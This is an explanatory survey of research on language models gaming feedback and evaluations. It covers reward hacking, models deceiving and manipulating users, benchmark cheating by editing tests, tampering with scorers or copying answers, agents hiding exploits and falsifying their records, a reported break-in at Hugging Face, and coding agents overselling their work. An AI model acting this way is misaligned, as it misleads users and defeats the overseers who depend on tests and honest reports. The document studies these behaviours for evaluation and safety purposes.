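Users reveal a great deal about themselves to a model, whereas it knows nothing about paid raters, who usually judge answers to somebody else's questions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns when its reward comes from the people it is talking to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers retrained Llama on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

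In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved when the model supported them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them to do it.

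Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers made most of the simulated therapy users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2 percent could be manipulated, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and to encourage only them. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward, because encouraging everyone would annoy 98 users in every 100, while encouraging nobody would miss the extra approval available from the other two. The descriptions of manipulable users often hinted that they were gullible, which made them easier to spot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed this hint.

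Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2 percent of users are manipulable, a developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a manipulable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity may include no such users, and the model trained with that share of manipulable users scored no worse on these tests than the original model.

Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, which made up to 75 percent of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved scores on the safety tests, which could make a developer overconfident. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

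These results all depend on simulated users, whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour in some settings. The GPT-4o update five months later provided some evidence from real users, which suggests that thumbs-up data can push a deployed model towards flattery, as expected from the simulations. OpenAI didn't mention any targeting of vulnerable users in its account of the update, so the evidence for that still comes from the experiment.

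### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

A company may care more about beating its rivals than about winning approval in general. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

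They then compared each trained model head-to-head with its original version on new items, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of the comparisons instead of 50 percent.

| Contest and harm | Model | Gain in win rate | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
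| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of these six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

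El and Zou's headline figures need careful reading. The 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media is correct for Qwen but amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred. Their summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deception, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so gains in popularity do not always reduce accuracy.

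Winning and harm are also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. The largest relative rise in sales misrepresentation, 57 percent, came from a version of Qwen whose win rate hardly improved. Retraining a model on its own writing may introduce errors whatever the audience likes. Comparing it with a model retrained on randomly chosen messages would measure this effect.

Real people agreed with the simulated audience in the one case El and Zou checked, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). The social media result is weaker evidence about engagement, because the simulated users only chose the post they preferred. Real platforms count clicks, shares and time spent, which people may give to posts they dislike.

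A company that trains its model this way gains customers only as long as its rivals don't do the same. If two equally good rivals both do it, each ends up with half the market again, but both models misrepresent more than before.

### Ranking models by public vote

Developers also compete for places in public rankings. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website run by Arena, formerly called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 20 points wins about 53 percent of the time.

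In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies had privately tested many versions before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the ranking, and they say this experience prompted the study.

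Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good. Suppose 27 such versions are scored independently, and each score has normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true score.

| Equal versions tested | Average excess in the best score |
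|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

This is the regressional failure from Manheim and Garrabrant's list. Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions. Noise of 10 points is realistic for a new entry. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap may reflect both luck and a real difference in appeal.

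LMArena disputed much of the study. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* already allowed every provider to test several versions before release, and The Decoder reported that LMArena's public reply stressed that only the publicly released model enters the ranking. LMArena also objected to the claim that open models received only 8.8 percent of the data, and put their share at 40.9 percent. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues give 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent for models whose developers publish only the trained parameters, for a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

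Researchers disagree more seriously about the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place, and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of that simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues assumed. Its own simulation of 50 identical submissions found negligible differences.

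The estimates can differ so much because the noise in a score depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents with known scores, the noise is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 10 points with 1,200 votes and 5 with 4,800. That increase in votes halves the excess for the best of 27 versions from about 20 points to about 10. New votes after release reduce it further, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues. If the winner keeps its original 1,200 votes and collects 3,600 new ones, the excess falls from 20 points to 5. A gain of 100 points from luck alone is therefore implausible for identical models, but a gain of 10 or 20 can still move a model up several places in its first weeks, when the press is paying attention.

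The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's reply missed the main point, that companies could publish their best result and keep the others secret. New votes can correct a lucky score, but not the score of a version that voters like for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly released version to the ranking separately.

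Training on Chatbot Arena's data can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different amounts of this data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent raised the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Some of that gain may be real progress at answering the kinds of questions the site's visitors ask, but a buyer with different needs would learn little from it.

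Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires providers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is identical to the one they will release. If the model isn't publicly available within two weeks of its score, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version. These rules prevent a company from winning votes with one model and then selling a different one, but the company can still comply by releasing the version that flatters users to everyone.

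## How do AI agents cheat on automatic tests?

A program checks the agent's work on an automatic test, so flattery does not work, but agents have found other ways to raise their scores. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it. Like gaming in general, cheating in this sense does not require intent.

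In a typical coding test, an agent is asked to fix a known bug in a program, and the grader then runs tests on the result. The agent can write code that passes the tests without fixing the bug. It can also weaken the tests, look up someone else's fix, or tamper with the software that records the score.

### Writing for the test

Suppose an AI agent has to write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the tests cover only 0, 37 and 100 degrees. A program that stores only those three answers passes every test but fails at any other temperature.

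In November 2025, CAISI published examples of AI agents cheating on tests, which it had found by searching its old test records with an AI tool. One came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past bugs in open-source software. The program contained an *assertion*, a line that stops the program if something it relies on is false. This assertion failed when certain entries overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead, so the program passed the tests but the duplicates remained. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks in ways like this, and found no such cases among the other four models it compared.

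An agent can also pass a test in an unintended way. In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, agents must exploit a known software flaw to produce a particular effect on a practice server, but the grader checks only for the effect. One task required GPT-4o to make the server stop responding by exploiting a flaw. GPT-4o overloaded the server with data instead, and the grader recorded a success even though the model had not shown that it could exploit the flaw.

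### Changing the test

An agent that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the task. CAISI found several models editing test files on SWE-bench Verified, for example to skip failing tests or change the expected results. The edits did not raise their scores, because the benchmark restores the original files before grading.

Ordinary work may have no such safeguard. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the August 2026 study of real coding sessions, describes an agent working in TypeScript, a programming language whose tools check that code handles each type of data correctly. The agent noted that it could fix the errors or turn off the checks for the test files. It turned them off throughout two folders because that was quicker.

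### Looking up the answer

CAISI uses the term *solution contamination* to mean that an agent gets the answer during a test. This can happen even if the answer was never in the model's training data. For example, in Cybench's security puzzles, the agent must find a secret string of text. Many of the puzzles come from past competitions, and people have posted solutions online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding a published solution, and one in which o3 did.

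Agents sometimes copy the answer from files that come with the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's stored history, which included the later fixes. The corrected score was 76.2 percent, about 5 points lower. Marking the copied answers wrong would have lowered it by about 20 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems without copying.

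*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that develops coding models, describes a similar leak. Poolside removed the history from its test files but then found other kinds of cheating, some of which it could not prevent by changing the benchmark alone.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking a test, identified it as BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and then searched for the answers and decoded them. Rogero counts two successful and 16 failed attempts to recover the answers in Anthropic's account, but these figures alone do not show how often the model made an attempt. The two successes show that encoding published answers is not enough to keep them from a capable agent with web access.

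METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found much more frequent attempts on another set of tasks. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers tests from February and March. According to Rogero, Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at programming tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. It used various elaborate methods to try to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. The 80 percent includes attempts that failed and comes from one model on an early version of one set of tasks, so it is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 cheats in general.

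### Interfering with the scorer

An agent can also attack the software that calculates the score. METR reported in 2025 that o3 had altered a time function that the scoring program relied on. If a task rewards speed, an agent that controls the clock can make a slow program appear fast.

Agents may also remove evidence of cheating. Wang, Li and colleagues mention a case Anthropic documented in which Claude Mythos Preview ran an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection.

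Interfering with the scorer can damage a test more than the other methods. A copied fix makes one answer unreliable, but an agent that controls the scorer can give itself full marks on every task, even those it has not attempted.

### What the graders allow

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported how much cheating the graders of eight well-known agent benchmarks would allow. They built a program solely to get high scores without solving any tasks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the program scored 100 percent on five benchmarks and roughly 100 percent on a sixth. It scored about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop computers.

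The same group then built BenchJack, a tool that looks for weaknesses in benchmarks, and applied it to ten of them. Wang, Li and colleagues report that BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task. In some cases the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent could change things that affected its score. In other cases the agent could access the answers, or the grader gave full marks to any response that contained the right words.

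These results show how the graders can be cheated, not how often ordinary models cheat. BenchJack searches the grader's code for a way around it, whereas an ordinary agent is trying to complete a task and may never look for a flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack found a way to make every test report success, but CAISI identified successful cheating in only seven (0.3 percent) of about 2,490 attempts by five models on the same benchmark.

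The two figures measure different things, and CAISI's is a minimum because its search tool may have missed some cases. The models it examined date from 2025 or earlier. Among Hamin and Edelman's minimum figures for other benchmarks, the highest is 4.8 percent, for CVE-Bench. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, but none guessed correctly.

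The audits are still a useful warning about future models. BenchJack's exploits could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test, so an ordinary agent could in principle use them too. Many of the flaws are also fixable. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, the researchers reduced the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100 percent to less than 10 percent.

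### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

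The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other method. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be attacked successfully through the specified weakness. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to trick the scorer instead. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

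The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they thought the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any string they had obtained by the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents put enormous effort into this, but the scorer did not check how they had obtained the strings.

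Wijk and colleagues are cautious about their findings. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident. Its analysis contained errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and was often written from the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript.

The records also have gaps, and agents falsified some of their recorded actions in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out more skilful ones.

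The investigation did not cover the agents' training, so it is also unclear how they came to behave like this. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The incident is therefore much better evidence of what a large group of capable agents can do than of how a typical product behaves.

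### Overstated success in ordinary work

When a coding agent works for a user, the user grades the work, often from the agent's own summary. Transluce studied how often these summaries are misleading, using 8,600 sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged each transcript against written rules.

Transluce defines *overselling* as giving a user the impression that the work is better, more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The agent must have had enough information to give an accurate account, but the definition does not require intent to deceive. The agent might say that the tests passed when it never ran them, leave an error out of its summary, or invent a result.

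Transluce also measured *monitor evasion*, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. It rated a case of either behaviour as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use.

| Behaviour | Source of sessions | Sessions with any case | Sessions with a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% |
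| Overselling | Transluce's staff | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion | Transluce's staff | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent was meant to ask a user how to design a piece of software and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 replies came back empty. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. The confused user then asked where the answers had come from.

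Most overselling was much milder, and only about one in 19 of the SWE-chat sessions with overselling contained a severe case. Another agent, for example, listed a new menu link as "verified working" after adding it without being able to see the page. Transluce counts this as overselling but considers it borderline. The 34.7 percent figure therefore includes serious falsehoods as well as claims that were probably true and easy for the user to check.

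The rate of overselling was six times as high in SWE-chat as among Transluce's staff, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for coding agents in general. The two groups may have had different tasks, models and working habits. Monitor evasion is even harder to compare, because an agent cannot evade a review if the user hasn't set one up. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because they had written unusually explicit rules for reviewing code.

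The AI judge could also make mistakes. To reduce false alarms, Transluce had a second model argue against every severe finding before deciding whether to keep it. Missed cases are harder to prevent, particularly when an agent misleads by leaving something out, because the judge then has to check the whole transcript to find the omission.

### Do the agents know they are cheating?

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that early systems found their tricks by accident, while recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and deliberately act to get a high score. The evidence for this is mainly agents' working notes.

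In the Hugging Face records, Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought their methods were acceptable.

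Agents sometimes acknowledge a rule just before breaking it. Transluce quotes an agent that noted its user had explicitly asked for a particular procedure, said it should follow that procedure, and then decided the fix was too small to need it. Rogero cites similar cases from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, in which agents mentioned an instruction not to cheat and ignored it.

Misunderstanding the task is unlikely to be the only reason agents cheat, because clearer instructions did not stop most of the cheating when METR tested them in 2025. METR added different sentences to a prompt and measured how often the model reward hacked. According to the figures Rogero reproduces, the rate was 80 percent with the original prompt and still 80 percent when the prompt asked the model not to cheat. It fell to 70 percent when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, but rose to 95 percent when the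 prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Rogero describes a joint experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. The model could therefore distinguish pleasing the grader from following instructions, and act on that distinction.

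Other cases have more innocent explanations. Poolside suggests that developers may not have given agents enough instruction about what counts as cheating. This plausibly explains why o3 sometimes looked up a newer version of the code it had to fix on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI had given the agents internet access so that they could install software, and a human programmer might well consult the newer version too. GPT-4o's instructions may likewise not have made clear that overloading the practice server was cheating, since the goal was to make the server stop responding.

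The BrowseComp case is less clear because the task was to find answers on the web, and the test's own answers were there. But Opus 4.6 had to recognise the test and decode those answers, so it is harder to believe that the model mistook this for ordinary research.

An agent can oversell its work without knowing it is doing anything wrong. If graders give higher scores to confident reports, training may teach a model to write "all tests pass" out of habit, much as it taught the boat-racing agent to circle the lagoon. Transluce excluded apparent honest mistakes from its severe cases, but it did not require proof that the agent knew its claim was false.

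The notes can be ambiguous. Rogero quotes a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The models may have known they were doing something that needed an excuse. But Thaman thinks they often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If so, many of them may not have regarded it as cheating.

An agent's notes do not always reveal why it acted as it did, so it may cheat knowingly without writing anything incriminating. Wang, Li and colleagues cite several studies of this problem as a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. The evidence that an agent knew it was cheating is strongest when it acknowledges a specific rule, breaks it and then tries to hide what it did. The evidence is much weaker when an agent happens to find an answer and uses it without having been told not to.

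## What makes cheating on tests more likely?

The same model can cheat often on one test and rarely on another. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks in one set of programming problems and 2.9 percent in another. To explain such differences, researchers vary conditions such as a test's difficulty or the wording of its instructions, and count how often agents cheat.

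### Harder tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied difficulty using text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding-tile 15-puzzle. Each agent also had access to a small simulated file system. A hidden file contained the solution, and the puzzle's source code had an exploitable bug. Because the researchers had planted both shortcuts, a simple program could record whether an agent used one, without a person or another AI model having to judge.

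The puzzles got harder in five steps, with fewer guesses allowed in Wordle, more disks in the tower or more shuffling of the tiles. For most of the five models and most puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, puzzle and level had only ten games, so the overall trend is more reliable than the rate at any one level.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found the same pattern in more realistic work, such as cleaning data and searching server logs. Each task had a standard version and a hard version with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. A successful honest run typically took 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3, and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Sonnet's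 could easily be due to chance, but if difficulty made no difference, all 13 rates would rise in only about one in 8,000 experiments.

Cheating is more likely on harder tasks, probably because difficulty makes honest work less rewarding while the shortcut stays as easy as before. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. In one run, o3 noticed a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls. If honest work succeeds 95 percent of the time on an easy task and 40 percent on a hard one, while copying succeeds 90 percent of the time on both, an agent that has learned to do whatever scores best will work honestly on the easy task and copy on the hard one.

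Agents may cheat more when they are unsure their work is correct, as well as when a task takes more effort. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against hidden data, so the agent could not confirm that its work was correct. But these chains were also longer, so it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of effort.

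### Impossible tasks

Zhong and colleagues made it impossible to pass the tests honestly. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct program returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test expects 3. They told the agents to follow the description when the two conflicted, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

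Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the altered test and gave the expected answer. A few redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

A model can cheat often on some impossible tasks and rarely on others. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large programs with many files, but on only 2.9 percent of the short, self-contained puzzles. The agents also had more tools on the SWE-bench tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the complexity or the tools made the difference.

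Some models cheat much less when they have an acceptable way to stop. In a version of the SWE-bench tasks where two tests contradicted each other, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Across all the models, letting agents try again after a failure raised the cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent, while honest performance on the original tasks improved from 80 to 83 percent.

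These rates apply when agents are stuck, which is not most of the time. But evaluators sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, as they did in the security test that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Memory of earlier shortcuts

Agents increasingly work for long periods and remember what they did before. To study this, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the full record of earlier games available. The three models that cheated each played 20 of these series. They often played several games before discovering the file with the solution. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again in later games.

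Once an AI system has found the file, reading it again takes only one command, which is a simpler explanation for the behaviour Roth and colleagues call "addictive". If the search takes nine commands, the shortcut takes ten commands in the first game and one in every later game.

The pattern is good evidence that what a model remembers affects its behaviour. If a model remembered nothing between games, cheating in one could not make it more likely to cheat in the next. The pattern is weaker evidence that memory increases cheating overall, since a model might also remember an honest strategy that worked. A direct test would compare rates of cheating in the same ten games with and without the memory.

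### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so it could teach a model to look for shortcuts. Thaman tested this by comparing V3 and R1-Zero, two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that share the same design and initial training on text. After that initial training, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task.

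Size, design and initial training can't explain the difference in cheating, because the two models share all three. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the margins of error are far apart. But R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3 and wasn't trained on the example answers. If those examples taught V3 to follow instructions carefully, their absence might be why R1-Zero cheats more. Thaman therefore describes the result as strong evidence about the whole training procedure, not a clean test of reinforcement learning. One pair of models from one developer also can't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

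Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four more pairs of models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In each pair, one model was a version of the other that developers had further trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The tests covered eight situations, most unrelated to programming. In one, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service bot could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers.

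The further-trained model cheated more in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The smallest increase was in the pair of OLMo models. This pair is the closest of the four to a test of reinforcement learning itself because the earlier version had already learned from examples of long reasoning, although the developers also used another method of training on preferences. On average, cheating roughly quadrupled in the programming tasks but rose by only 43 percent in the others. This would make sense if models learn shortcuts mainly in the kinds of task they practise, since developers use a lot of programming problems for this training. Part of the increase occurred because some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to complete the more complicated tasks, even by cheating.

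The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. R1, another descendant of V3, cheated 56 percent more often than V3 in these eight situations, while R1-Zero cheated about 23 times as often as V3 in Thaman's tasks. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to a high rate of cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained with it, among other methods, and Thaman recorded no cheating by either on the standard tasks.

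### Gaming without practice

A model can game a task without practising it first. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of simple grid-based games from 2017 so that language models can play them as text. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score that reflects what the designers wanted. The models had no training on these games and saw only the grid, their own position and the available moves.

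In a simplified boat race, the visible reward comes from stepping on arrow tiles around a circuit. GPT-5-mini found that it could step onto one tile, step back and repeat, much like the boat-racing agent in the lagoon. It wrote in its notes that it had been moving back and forth, but it continued. In another game, models took a short cut through a hazard whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were apparently not trying to avoid being caught. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward in that game but only 13.4 on the hidden score.

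Some of this may be confusion, since nobody had told the models what the games were for. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps of the race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A version of the same model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told, so both the instructions and the model's ability to work out the goal made a difference.

Confusion can also make a model look safe. In a game that tests whether agents resist being switched off, the reasoning version of Qwen scored well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

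The researchers then trained smaller models on the games by reinforcement learning. Visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They think the models could find a fairly rewarding routine immediately, and training reinforced it before the models discovered anything better. These experiments show that gaming can appear before any training on a task, but not that it can appear without reinforcement learning, because the large models had probably already been trained extensively this way on mathematics and programming.

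### What a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards good work, a model that does good work to please the grader looks exactly like one that does it for the user. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where pleasing the grader conflicts with serving the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing what a model believed about its grader. In this experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 tended to side with the grader.

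Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided stating these preferences in the prompt because the model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly.

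Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise for an early and a late stage of o3's training.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

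At the late stage, the model kept its promise mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The documents described both what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, and a model that cared more about the leaders would have shown the opposite pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also found the effect beyond honesty when they repeated the experiment with matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. The result changed comparatively little when the conflicting preferences belonged to two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to anything it read in the documents.

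Learning to cheat can also make a model's behaviour depend more on its grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to reward hack. Reversing the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the trained version's by 86.

The o3 results come from versions that had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. They also apply only to the programming tasks the researchers tested. They are still the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue the grader's approval itself, rather than just a collection of separate tricks.

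### Telling an agent not to cheat

In a 2025 METR experiment, the cheating rate was 80 percent with the original prompt and between 70 and 95 percent with each of four requests added to it, which suggested that instructions hardly help. The differences between the prompts may mean very little. The rates are in steps of 5 points, as they would be if each prompt were tried 20 times, and the rise from 80 to 95 percent would then be only three more cases of cheating. The experiment is better evidence that none of the requests solved the problem than that one of them made it worse.

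Other experiments have found larger effects. Zhong and colleagues compared a loose prompt with a strict one that told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles with three different prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

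| Test | Model | Cheating with looser prompt | Cheating with strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Kouremetis, hacking puzzles | Average of 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% |

Kouremetis reports that stricter prompts increased cheating in four models. However, the total of 1,518 runs implies only one attempt per model, puzzle and prompt. One extra case of cheating therefore raises a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points, so some of these increases may be due to chance. More worryingly, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers, which the prompt had forbidden, to probing the system that ran the test.

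Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that naming the forbidden shortcut reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated anyway. This nearly eliminated cheating in the sales task but helped much less in the programming tasks. The researchers expect smaller benefits in real use because developers can forbid only the specific shortcuts they think of. In a data-entry task, the researchers instead told agents to skip any item the agents couldn't complete. The share that invented an answer fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7 percent.

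General warnings are less effective but still help. Roth and colleagues found that telling agents to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five models they tested, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it further, though not to zero. Threats made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less when the prompt said that the agent's existence depended on winning.

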